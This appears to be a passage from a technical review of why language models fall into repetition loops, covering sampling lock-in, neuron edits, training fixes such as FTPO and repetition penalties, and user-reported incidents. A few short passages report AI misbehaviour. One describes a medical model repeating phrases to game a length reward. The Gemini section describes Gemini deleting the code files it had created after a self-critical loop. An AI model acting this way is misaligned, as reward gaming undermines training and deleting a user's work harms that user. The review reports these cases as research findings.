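Whether a loop ends depends mostly on whether the chance of escape shrinks as the loop continues. With a constant 10% chance per repetition, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of loops survive 50 repetitions. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each time, the share that survives is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 81%, so about 81% of loops never end. This happens because the halving chances never add up to more than 0.2, while constant chances add up without limit. Self-reinforcement also reduces the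 chance of escape as the loop continues, though the decline need not follow such a simple rule.

Sampling settings can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 90%. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only token kept. When this is true of every token in the repeated passage, the model cannot leave the loop. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model cannot leave once each of the loop's tokens is the most probable one.

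Chen and Wang measured how soon this happens in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, by placing up to 200 copies of a passage in the context. Depending on the model, half of the sentences reached the 0.9 threshold at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions. These are the shares of 150 test passages, mostly ordinary sentences, that stayed locked throughout the last ten repetitions, for the families with more than one size:

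| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B: 100% | | 7B: 99% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B: 99% | 4B: 100% | 8B: 99% |
| Llama 3 | 3B: 95% | | 8B: 100% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 71% | | 9B: 95% |

In the Qwen families, the larger models lock into a loop about as often as the smaller ones. In the other two families, the larger models lock more often. Gemma-2-9B also had the strongest self-reinforcement of all eleven models after 200 repetitions. Within this range of sizes, larger models are no better at leaving a verbatim loop once the copies are in their context.

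In the survey by Pipis and colleagues, many of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's loops no longer counted when the rule required 60 occurrences. It now seems more likely that these loops started later or repeated longer passages than that the model often escaped them, although Chen and Wang did not test a model as large as 32B.

How often a model locks is also a poor predictor of how often it loops. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which looped in half of its greedy AIME responses, locked on 88% of the passages. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no reasoning training, locked on 99%. The passages were not reasoning text, and the researchers supplied the copies, so the test leaves out whatever makes a reasoning model start repeating itself.

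A loop can continue to the output limit without locking completely. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 0.6 and with no tokens excluded, a loop can never lock. Qwen3-4B still looped to the limit in 53 of 360 responses, compared with 59 under its recommended settings, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 40, compared with 54. At temperature 1, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

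### Neurons and attention heads

Some researchers have tried to trace loops to individual components of the model. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a model has written "the word is the pair" once, an induction head makes "pair" more likely when the text reaches "the word is the" again. Researchers usually attribute self-reinforcement to these heads, according to Chen and Wang, whose measurements do not test this.

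A neuron is a unit within a layer that activates to varying degrees and adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signal. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons linked to repetition in four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each model, with at least 50 tokens before and after the point where the repetition began, and compared each neuron's activity on either side of that point. This comparison shows only correlation, since a neuron could become active because the text repeats. But when they changed the activity of the neurons they found, the probability of repeated tokens also changed. According to Lazaridis and colleagues, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) later reduced repetition by disabling components at particular depths, while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Neither study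 compares how often small and large models start loops.

Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed neurons in the Gemma 4 models and checked complete responses for loops. They ranked neurons by how much each one appeared to raise or lower the probability of the looping token, then tried editing the highest-ranked ones. In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the output of one neuron reduced the number of loops from 13 in 128 responses to none.

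That result came from the same prompts and random seeds that the researchers used to choose the edit. On new prompts and seeds, the edit removed five loops but introduced three, so the total fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses. The number of responses that ended normally fell from 90 to 81. A version that changed two neurons left only one loop in the new test, but it also made E2B's lists less complete.

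Edits to the other models gave mixed results. To check whether the choice of neurons mattered, the researchers also made five random edits of the same kind and size in each model:

| Model | Components changed | Loops in the new test (of 96) | Better than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 26B-A4B | 3 expert blocks | 9 → 6 | No |
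| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 | Only with reasoning on |

The results for E4B, and for the 31B model with reasoning on, are good evidence that the chosen neurons help produce these loops, but they do not establish a general loop mechanism. When the researchers repeated their analysis on six looping outputs per model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they originally chose. Even for the same prompt, the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 21% in the 31B model. In E2B, the signal for the looping token was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the edits that worked best were in layers 10 and 12.

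The 31B model needed changes to hundreds of times as many neurons as the small models. This is only weak evidence that repetition is spread more widely in larger networks, because the researchers did not search exhaustively for small edits and, for this model, combined candidates from two prompts.

With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the edits still reduced loops in E2B and E4B. In the two larger models, they mostly replaced verbatim repetition with endless self-correction. Removing a neuron's contribution may stop a model from repeating an episode title, but it cannot supply the correct title.

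## What changes in training and sampling do to loop rates

If something causes loops, changing it should change the loop rate. Researchers and developers have changed the training text, the training method and the rule for picking tokens. They usually kept the model the same size, so their results show how far a small model's loop rate can fall.

### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues tested whether models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and medical papers, sorted the texts in each by how repetitive they were, and divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a GPT-2 model on each part and measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive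 text under greedy decoding, and they amplified the repetition in their training text more than tenfold.

Repetitive texts may also differ from others in subject or style, so this correlation does not settle the cause. The researchers therefore kept the text the same and changed how the model could use it. In normal training, a model can predict a word by attending to an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. The researchers hid repeated phrases from the model's attention at a rate of 60%, a method they call repetition dropout. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens at random. These are the results for Wikipedia text:

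| Training | Repeated word pairs in the output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| (Human text) | 3.6% | |

Hiding repeated phrases removed almost four fifths of the repetition, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, because a repeated word is often the right word. An article about generals, for example, will mention generals again. When the researchers hid earlier mentions of such topic words from a normally trained model, it gave the later ones a noticeably lower probability. A model therefore has to learn some copying to predict text well. Since repetition dropout mainly weakens copying, the results are better evidence of why loops continue than of why they start.

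Li and colleagues also re-examined the method of Fu and colleagues, who had reduced repetition by merging word pairs that contain a common next word. Merging all such pairs lowered the share of repeated pairs from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that already occurred more than once in a sentence, about a quarter as many words, lowered it almost as much, to 43.6%. Merging an equally large random selection raised it to 52.4%. The method therefore seems to work mostly by removing repetition from the training text.

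In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and much less after that, and the 66B model still repeated itself heavily. Fine-tuning data made a large difference at a fixed size. Before fine-tuning, 48% of the word pairs that Llama 2 7B wrote were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 15%. Fine-tuning instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is almost twice as repetitive, raised it to 54%. The two sets differ in other ways too, so repetition in the data may not account for the whole gap.

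None of these models wrote long chains of thought, but Pipis and colleagues suggest that the restating and backtracking in reasoning traces may have a similar effect. Developers cannot simply delete such passages, because a model needs them to learn how to correct its mistakes.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a post from January 2026, gives the loop rate of a 1.2B reasoning model after each stage of its later training:

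| Stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

This model's mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, seems to have already included reasoning traces. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic traces barely changed the loop rate. The large drops came in the two stages that used the model's own responses. This makes sense, because a model trained only to reproduce good traces gets no feedback on its own loops.

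Preference training makes a preferred response more probable and a rejected one less probable. For each prompt, Liquid AI had the model write six candidates, one of them with greedy decoding, and another language model scored them. The highest-scoring candidate became the preferred response. The lowest-scoring one became the rejected response unless a candidate looped, in which case the looping candidate was rejected instead, regardless of its score. Early in reinforcement learning, Liquid AI also subtracted points for repeated word sequences.

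By the end, the loop rate had fallen by a factor of more than 40, with the model's size unchanged at 1.2 billion parameters. It is unclear how much the repetition penalty contributed, because the same stage also included training in mathematics, tool use and following instructions, and merging many versions of the model.

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce loops. The light round used to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus had almost no effect on them. In principle, rewarding correct answers should discourage doom loops even without a penalty for looping, since a response that never reaches an answer gets no reward. But in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails.

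*DeLoop* (2026) measured this problem in Qwen3-8B working as an agent, carrying out tasks through a series of actions. The study counted repeated actions as loops, rather than repeated text. When the researchers rewarded only actions that exactly matched a known correct one, scores differed in just 2.7% of the groups of attempts, and the loop rate stayed at 52.7%. More varied sampling raised the share of groups with differing scores to 20.5% and lowered the loop rate to 32.7%. A penalty on each looping action worked best, lowering the rate to 15.0%, while a single reward for the whole run left it at 47.3%. The agent trained with the per-action penalty also looped less when the researchers shortened its history in a way not used in training. In that test, the loop rate fell from 65.3% to 24.7%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 18.0% to 25.7%.

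A badly chosen reward can encourage repetition. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model that was rewarded partly for length and began to repeat phrases, which raised its score. The team then added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) penalizes repetition more heavily the earlier it starts, and reports that the penalty made the training of a 7B model more stable.

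Rewarding individual steps may help with text as well. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a method that scores each step separately produced loops in 26.5% of responses on AIME 2025, compared with 48.1% for a related method called RaR. But the paper counts a response as looping if it contains more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeats a step heading, or has more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. By this definition, Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8% of its responses, and those responses were correct more often than the others (25.9% compared with 16.1%). The loop counts therefore include a lot of reconsideration and formatting, so the paper's rates are weak evidence about doom loops.

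### Training at the token where a loop begins

Reinforcement learning and preference training change how a model writes whole responses, so it is hard to tell which change reduced the loops. Final token preference optimization (FTPO) trains the model at only one position in each looping response, where the model starts to repeat itself. Liquid AI applied the method to loops in July 2026, and *Jais 3* later used it on all six of its models.

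To collect loops from the models themselves, the Jais 3 developers had each one answer prompts on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and conversation at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.4, where loops are most common. They then used Liquid AI's detector to find the loops. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token. If a response repeats "So the word is the pair", for example, the rejected token is the second "So".

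Next, the developers took the model's 20 most probable tokens at that position. They removed the rejected token, then any token less than 1% as probable as the most probable one left. The rest, perhaps "Now", "Let" and "If", became the chosen tokens. The developers didn't check whether any of them led to a correct solution.

Training then raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. If z_c is the logit of a chosen token, z_r that of the rejected token, and C the set of chosen tokens, the main part of the loss for Jais 3 is

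$$\ell=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}w_c\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,2-\Delta_c}\right),\qquad \Delta_c=z_c-z_r$$

The weight w_c is 1 while the chosen token is less probable than the rejected one, and it shrinks to 0 as the margin Δ_c grows to 2. At that margin, the chosen token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the rejected one, and training no longer adjusts it. A chosen token with a margin of −1 adds 3.05 to the sum, and one with a margin of 1 adds 0.66. Another term in the loss penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens, which keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to what it was.

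In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the tokens that most often started a loop were "the" (11.4% of loops), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and "But" (2.5%). Other tokens started about three quarters of the loops, and words of self-correction started only a small part. If the tokens that most often start loops dominate the training examples, the model learns to avoid them everywhere and reasons worse, so both developers reduced their share.

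The developers have to stop training early. For Jais 3, they stopped once about 35% of the chosen tokens had become more probable than the rejected one. Liquid AI reports that stopping at this point typically reduces loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, while longer training tends to damage the model and often creates new loops. Even when training stops at the right time, other tokens can start to trigger loops elsewhere, and Liquid AI sometimes repeats the procedure to remove them.

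The results are large. In the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint, the loop rate on difficult prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. The Jais 3 models went through reinforcement learning afterwards, and their rates, averaged over temperatures 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, were as follows:

| Jais 3 model | Before FTPO | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
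| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Reinforcement learning lowered the loop rate further in every model. Its repetition penalty applied only to the final answer, not to the reasoning before it, but a response that hit the length limit in mathematics or programming lost its reward, so doom loops still lowered the model's score. This differs from the result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, perhaps because loops were already rare here and most groups of attempts contained some that finished.

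### Fewer loops without more knowledge

FTPO removed the relation between size and looping in Jais 3. Before FTPO, the 0.9B model looped almost six times as often as the 375B model. Afterwards it looped slightly less often than the 375B model, and at the end of training it had the lowest rate of all six models. Small models may therefore be likely to loop after ordinary training, but a short correction can remove nearly all of their loops.

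The correction trained each Jais 3 model on only about 11,000 positions in its own text, with no worked solutions or correct answers, yet benchmark scores rose. Liquid AI reports higher scores on all benchmarks for LFM2.5-2.6B and a marked increase for Qwen3.5-4B, and FTPO added about two points to the 7B Jais 3 model's average on Arabic tests. Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to the removal of loops that had kept the model from reaching answers it could already produce. This is the most plausible explanation, since nothing in the training examples would improve a model's mathematics. It implies that some loops occur on problems the model can solve.

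Training that reduces looping does not necessarily teach the model the right step at the points where it used to get stuck. Suppose that training completely removed the cyclic step from the earlier example with five indistinguishable hard steps. Greedy decoding would always move on instead of looping, but it would still pick the right step only one time in five because the learning error would remain.

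Other details suggest that the underlying problem persists. Loops reappear at new tokens after a first round of FTPO. The 3.7B and 7B Jais 3 models also kept little of the benefit of K2-Horizon's short round of FTPO against loops. If FTPO had taught them to recognise the right steps, more of the benefit would probably have survived, though later training can erase real knowledge too.

Both developers used the same detector to find loops for training and to count them afterwards, and it misses reworded loops. A model could therefore have learned to vary its wording without making more progress, as the large Gemma 4 models did when researchers edited their neurons. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because benchmark scores also rose, and a model that rewords the same idea until it reaches the length limit doesn't answer. A more direct test would be to grade the new responses to the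 prompts that used to end in loops. Mostly correct answers would mean that the model had mainly been stuck in a habit of wording, rather than lacking the ability to solve the problems.

### Penalties on repeated text

A user who cannot retrain a model can still change how it picks tokens, usually by adding a repetition penalty. Liquid AI calls this penalty a band-aid that can make a model perform worse. Chen and Wang worked out when such a penalty can end a loop.

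Some penalties have a fixed maximum, such as the presence penalty, which subtracts the same amount however often a token has occurred. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 raises the probability at which a loop locks from 0.9 to as much as 0.961, and a penalty of 3 to as much as 0.9945. Self-reinforcement often pushes the probabilities of repeated tokens past these levels anyway. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, 77% to 100% of repeated passages stayed locked despite a presence penalty of 1.

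A frequency penalty grows each time a token occurs, so it ends loops more reliably, but it also lowers the probability of ordinary words that a long text needs to repeat. With a frequency penalty of 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B looped to the length limit in 7 of 360 structured responses, down from 54 without the penalty, but it produced only 43% of the items that the prompts asked for, down from 66%.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is more selective. It looks at the last few tokens, searches for the same sequence earlier in the text, and penalises the token that followed it there. The longer the match, the larger the penalty:

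$$d=0.8\times1.75^{\,M-2}$$

M is the length of the match in tokens, and matches shorter than two tokens carry no penalty. At M = 3 the penalty is 1.4, which makes the token about 4 times less probable relative to tokens without a penalty. A penalty of 13.1 at M = 7 makes it about 500,000 times less probable. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that DRY halved the loop rate of Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B without a measurable loss on tests of knowledge, conversation and school mathematics, while an ordinary repetition penalty did worse on the same tests.

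In smaller models, Chen and Wang found a considerable cost. They tested accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH-500:

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | −14.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −5.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −11.4 points |

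Mathematics needs exact repetition, because each line of a derivation copies expressions from the line before. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. On 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems that this model lost under DRY, its response reached the token limit, so a remedy for endless responses can also keep a model from finishing. On tasks that required copying a fixed note into every record, both models scored zero and inserted extra spaces into later copies, which broke the exact match that DRY penalizes.

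DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it does not match repeated text across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. In tables and structured data, these characters appear every few tokens, so the match never gets long and the penalty stays small. When the models wrote freely, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between such characters.

Chen and Wang propose a penalty that counts how often the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. A loop soon triggers it, unlike a short expression in a proof. When they used it in place of DRY's penalty, accuracy on the four tests stayed within about one point of the original. Only 1 of 1,800 structured responses from five models looped to the limit, compared with 150 under DRY and 319 under the recommended settings. The penalty still interferes when a user wants the same passage several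 times.

These results support the account of self-reinforcement. A model that has started to copy can often be pushed out of the loop, provided the push keeps growing. They say less about why models of different sizes start loops at different rates. Chen and Wang gave the same prompts to Qwen3-4B and to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token:

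| Sampling | Qwen3-4B (500 responses) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (200 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 15.6% | 4.5% |
| With DRY | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| With a presence penalty of 1 | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 1, no tokens excluded | 7.4% | 0.5% |

Every change reduced loops in both Qwen models, but the smaller one still looped more each time, whereas in Jais 3, FTPO closed the gap in loop rates between sizes. This comparison is weak because the Qwen models belong to different generations and the larger one looped only nine times even at the recommended settings. It does fit the idea that sampling rules help a model leave loops, while training can stop it from entering them.

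### Temperature before and after loops are trained away

Raising the temperature reduced looping in all nine reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues surveyed. Developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend a fairly high temperature to prevent loops. However, Liquid AI still saw significant looping at a temperature of 0.67.

Chen and Wang point out that the order in which temperature and nucleus sampling are applied also matters. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, applies nucleus sampling first, which discards unlikely tokens. If only the loop's next token remains, the model will choose it at any temperature. Transformers, another widely used library, applies the temperature first. Lowering it to 0.7 then makes it easier to get trapped in a loop, because a token needs a probability of only about 0.82, instead of 0.9, to exclude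 all others.

Higher temperatures can also make a model complete less of its task. When Chen and Wang ran Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, it repeated fewer items than at its recommended settings, but the share of requested items it delivered fell from 66% to 47%. The same change raised Qwen3-4B's share from 34% to 40%. Whether added randomness helps overall seems to depend on how much loops were hurting the model's performance.

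Liquid AI's results show this trade-off within a single model. Before FTPO, the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint looped less and scored higher on benchmarks as temperature rose. After FTPO, it scored best close to greedy decoding and worse at temperature 1. Qwen3.5-4B followed the same pattern. Liquid AI suspects that high temperatures had helped reasoning models mostly by preventing loops, rather than by letting them explore different approaches, as many developers believe. In Jais 3, loops were most common at the lowest temperature before FTPO and slightly more common at higher temperatures afterwards.

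These findings support Pipis and colleagues' view that temperature is a stopgap. Random choices compensate for a fault in what the model has learned, and once training removes the loops, the same randomness mostly adds mistakes. But the two groups focus on different faults. Liquid AI targets the preference for the token that restarts a passage, while Pipis and colleagues are concerned with the low probability of the right next step, which they think also explains the students' longer responses at high temperatures. FTPO could correct the preference for restarting without raising the probability of the right next step. A treated student would then stop looping but still need more text than its teacher to solve the same problem.

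It is also too early to recommend low temperatures for every model that doesn't loop. Liquid AI's conclusion is based on two models, with 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, and Jais 3's developers still recommend fairly high temperatures for their finished models.

To reduce the learning errors, Pipis and colleagues suggest, as future work, changing the traces that students learn from. A developer could find the points in a teacher's trace that the student predicts badly and add a short hint at each one to make the next step easier to learn. In the trace on pairs of letters, such a hint might say that no two letters after G can share a pair. Unlike a penalty or a higher temperature, the hint would give the student information that points to the right step.

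## Loops reported by developers and users

Technical reports, model documentation and bug reports also describe loops that people ran into outside experiments. These accounts can show that a model loops and what the loop looks like. They seldom give a loop rate, because few writers count the responses that ended normally. They also can't show that model size causes the loops, since the models also differ in training, software and sampling settings.

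### Small Qwen models that do not stop reasoning

The most detailed account of small models comes from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's new coding model with several others. On a "non-trivial fraction" of prompts, the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never wrote the marker that ends the reasoning, and continued indefinitely. The researchers add that without a limit, these models score close to zero on benchmarks. Scores that low are hard to explain unless the fraction was large.

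The researchers solved the problem by limiting the number of reasoning tokens in vLLM, a program for running models. They set the limit to 32,000 for every reasoning model in the comparison. Larger models in the two Qwen families seemed to stop much more reliably, but the researchers don't name them or give counts.

Kojic and colleagues describe reasoning that does not end, but some of the traces may have been overthinking or slow progress rather than repetition. Their output limit is close to the 32,768 tokens that Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, recommends for most questions to Qwen3-4B, but below the 38,912 it recommends for competition problems.

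Sampling settings probably also contributed. Most of the tests ran at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), which Qwen tells users of Qwen3-4B to avoid in thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions". But if the larger models ran at the same settings, greedy decoding cannot explain why they stopped more often.

With the limit in place, Qwen3.5-4B could still make good use of its reasoning. These are the scores of the two Qwen3.5 models in the comparison, in percent:

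| Test | 4B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 9B, thinking off | 9B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 38.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 73.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.0 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Tool use (BFCL v4) | 52.0 | 42.9 | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Answers preferred to those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.6 | 40.5 | 77.8 | 56.7 |

On AIME, thinking raised the 4B model's score by 30 points, twice as much as it raised the 9B model's. On tool use, it lowered the 9B model's score by about 18 points and the 4B model's by about 9, and in the comparison of answers it lowered both models' scores by just over 20. These scores don't show that runaway reasoning hurt the 4B model in particular. They may not reflect some of the damage, because a model that the program cuts off mid-loop still gives an answer, which may be right if the model had found it before the loop began.

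Kojic and colleagues are not sure why the smallest Qwen models loop, but they suspect the models lacked on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own recent responses. This would fit Liquid AI's 1.2B model, whose loops became rare only in the training stages that used the model's own responses.

However, much depends on what the training rewards. In an early reinforcement learning run, the version of Mellum 2 that was supposed to answer directly began to reason in its answers. Its mathematics responses averaged 7.3 words of reconsideration, such as "wait" and "actually". The researchers then reduced the reward for correct responses with many such words, and the average in the final run was 0.6. They also dropped any response that exceeded the length limit from the training calculation, so doom loops were not directly penalised. The Jais 3 developers, by contrast,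 removed the reward when a mathematics or programming response hit the limit.

### Warnings from developers

Reinforcement learning alone is not always enough to prevent loops. On the page that accompanies its R1 models, DeepSeek reports "endless repetition" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. It learned to reason through extensive reinforcement learning, without first being trained on example responses. It also mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read. To address these problems, DeepSeek trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on a set of examples before reinforcement learning. A shortage of reinforcement learning may still explain the small Qwen models' behaviour.

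The examples did not remove the problem entirely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers' paper on the model, mentions excessive reasoning on simple questions, but such overthinking need not involve a loop. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes repetitive loops in the full-size model. Its tests used sentences that mislead human readers, including comparative illusions such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds normal but makes no sense on a second reading. DeepSeek-R1 wrote over 1,000 more tokens on average about these illusions than about similar ordinary sentences, but it got stuck in loops on both. In a related test, it often kept reasoning after reaching an answer about an ordinary sentence, much as the Phi-4 models failed to stop after answering. The difficulty of the question is unlikely to be the reason.

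DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for the whole R1 series, from the 1.5B student to the 671B model, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. Qwen's warning against greedy decoding also applies to more than one size, since NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* repeats it for the 8B model. Because the developers give the same advice for small and large models, we can't infer from it which loop more. The recommended settings may make loops hard to see in published benchmark scores. DeepSeek, for example, tested its models at temperature 0.6 and took 64 responses per question, whereas Pipis and colleagues found their highest loop rates in DeepSeek's students at temperature 0.

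Qwen suggests a presence penalty of 1.5 for users who still see endless repetition, but says higher values may make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The penalty is probably only a partial fix, since a presence penalty of 1 removed less than half of Qwen3-4B's loops in Chen and Wang's tests.

The software that runs a model can also cause loops. Unsloth, which makes tools for training and running models, found that QwQ-32B could write endlessly in llama.cpp when a repetition penalty was on. The cause was the order in which llama.cpp applied its sampling rules, and changing the order fixed the problem. QwQ-32B rarely looped in the survey by Pipis and colleagues, even with greedy decoding, but someone who ran it in llama.cpp with the wrong order could easily have concluded that the model was prone to loops.

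### Gemini's self-criticism

The best-known loop in a commercial model occurred in Google's Gemini. According to PC Gamer, Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a user's programming bug, then predicted its own "complete and total mental breakdown" and called itself a disgrace to its profession. It then called itself a disgrace to its family, its species, the planet, the universe and eventually "all possible and impossible universes", before writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

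The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the user reports of Gemini's looping to between June and early August 2025. In the June case, Gemini wrote that it was a fool and could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*. On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and promised a fix. Windows Central reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already reduced it. That figure is an upper limit, and it is unclear whether "traffic" means responses, conversations or users.

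Despite its unusual content, the loop develops much like those in small models. At first the sentences keep the same structure and only the last words change, as in the small Gemma model's list of constellations. Then the text repeats exactly. Duan and colleagues found the same order, from semantic to verbatim repetition, in open reasoning models. Self-reinforcement could explain why the self-criticism continued. The failed attempts to fix the bug may have started it, but Kilpatrick's post doesn't give a cause.

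*Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a programming assistant that a Google employee was building on Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the employee had it read all the documents in a folder at once, Gemini usually repeated itself a few times, and sometimes it wrote the same sentences until the employee stopped the program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked well with the same instructions and tools and did not loop.

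Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such loops in the LoopBench survey, but it did not have to read a folder of documents before working on the survey's puzzles and calculations. Bug reports can help researchers find triggers like this one, which they could then test at several model sizes.

Large models can also get stuck switching back and forth between two answers. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's testing and behaviour. A detector that looks only for repeated text could miss such a loop if the model words each change of mind differently.

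### Agents that repeat their actions

A model working as an agent can also repeat actions, such as editing a file or running a search. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user describes two such loops. In the first, the model writes a large file, rejects the result, and starts again with a different approach, several times over. In the second, it repeats the same reasoning and the same tool call, with the same settings, dozens of times or without end.

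The first form is a longer cycle than most loops in the surveys. Each new version of the file may differ from the last, and may even improve on it. The second form is closer to a verbatim loop. A tool usually returns the same result for the same request, which adds another near-copy to the context. Self-reinforcement could then make the next identical call more likely, although nobody has tested this in Qwen3.6.

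The user tried many versions of vLLM and almost every available version of the model, and the problem occurred with all of them. But the versions named in the post store the model's parameters at reduced precision, which may have contributed. The user also complains that nobody else mentions the problem, so it may depend on an unusual setup. Chen and Wang found few loops in the same model, but they tested it on writing text, not on taking actions.

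In these accounts, a model's size doesn't neatly predict whether it will repeat words or repeat ideas and actions. Gemini produced some of the plainest verbatim loops, and small models can also go through long cycles. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, kept reaching the same contradiction. Long cycles of action may seem typical of large models partly because people give them longer tasks. The measurements on agents can't show whether the kind of loop depends on size either, because *DeLoop* studied only an 8B model and *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* counted any return to an earlier page as a loop.

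### Which loops people notice

Large commercial models have far more users than most small ones, so even a rare failure will produce many complaints. A chatbot that calls itself a disgrace 86 times also makes a better news story than a small model that repeats the same sum until it runs out of tokens. However, some small models are widely used too. Qwen3-4B's page shows about 10.5 million downloads in one month, though one user or company can account for many of them.

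Loops are also less visible in commercial services, where operators often limit the length of the reasoning or show users only a summary of it. Operators can also catch loops automatically. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a study of small models that transcribe scanned documents, mentions programs that detect repetition as the model writes, and automatic retries with a different model or decoding rule. A person who runs a small model at home usually has no such protection and can read the whole trace. These differences make small models look worse by comparison, but the larger number of people using commercial models has the opposite effect, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

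Operators have a financial reason to catch loops even when users don't complain. A looping response takes up memory on the graphics processor until it reaches the token limit, leaving less room for other requests. In some of Cardoso and colleagues' tests, one looping request nearly doubled the processor time and cost of answering a set of requests.

Cardoso and colleagues want developers to publish loop rates along with other test results, and do so for their own 3B and 7B models. Both models had gone through preference training with looping transcriptions as the rejected examples. On the final test, the 3B model looped in 0.20% of cases and the 7B model in 0.40%, so the smaller model did not loop more on this task, which requires no chain of thought.

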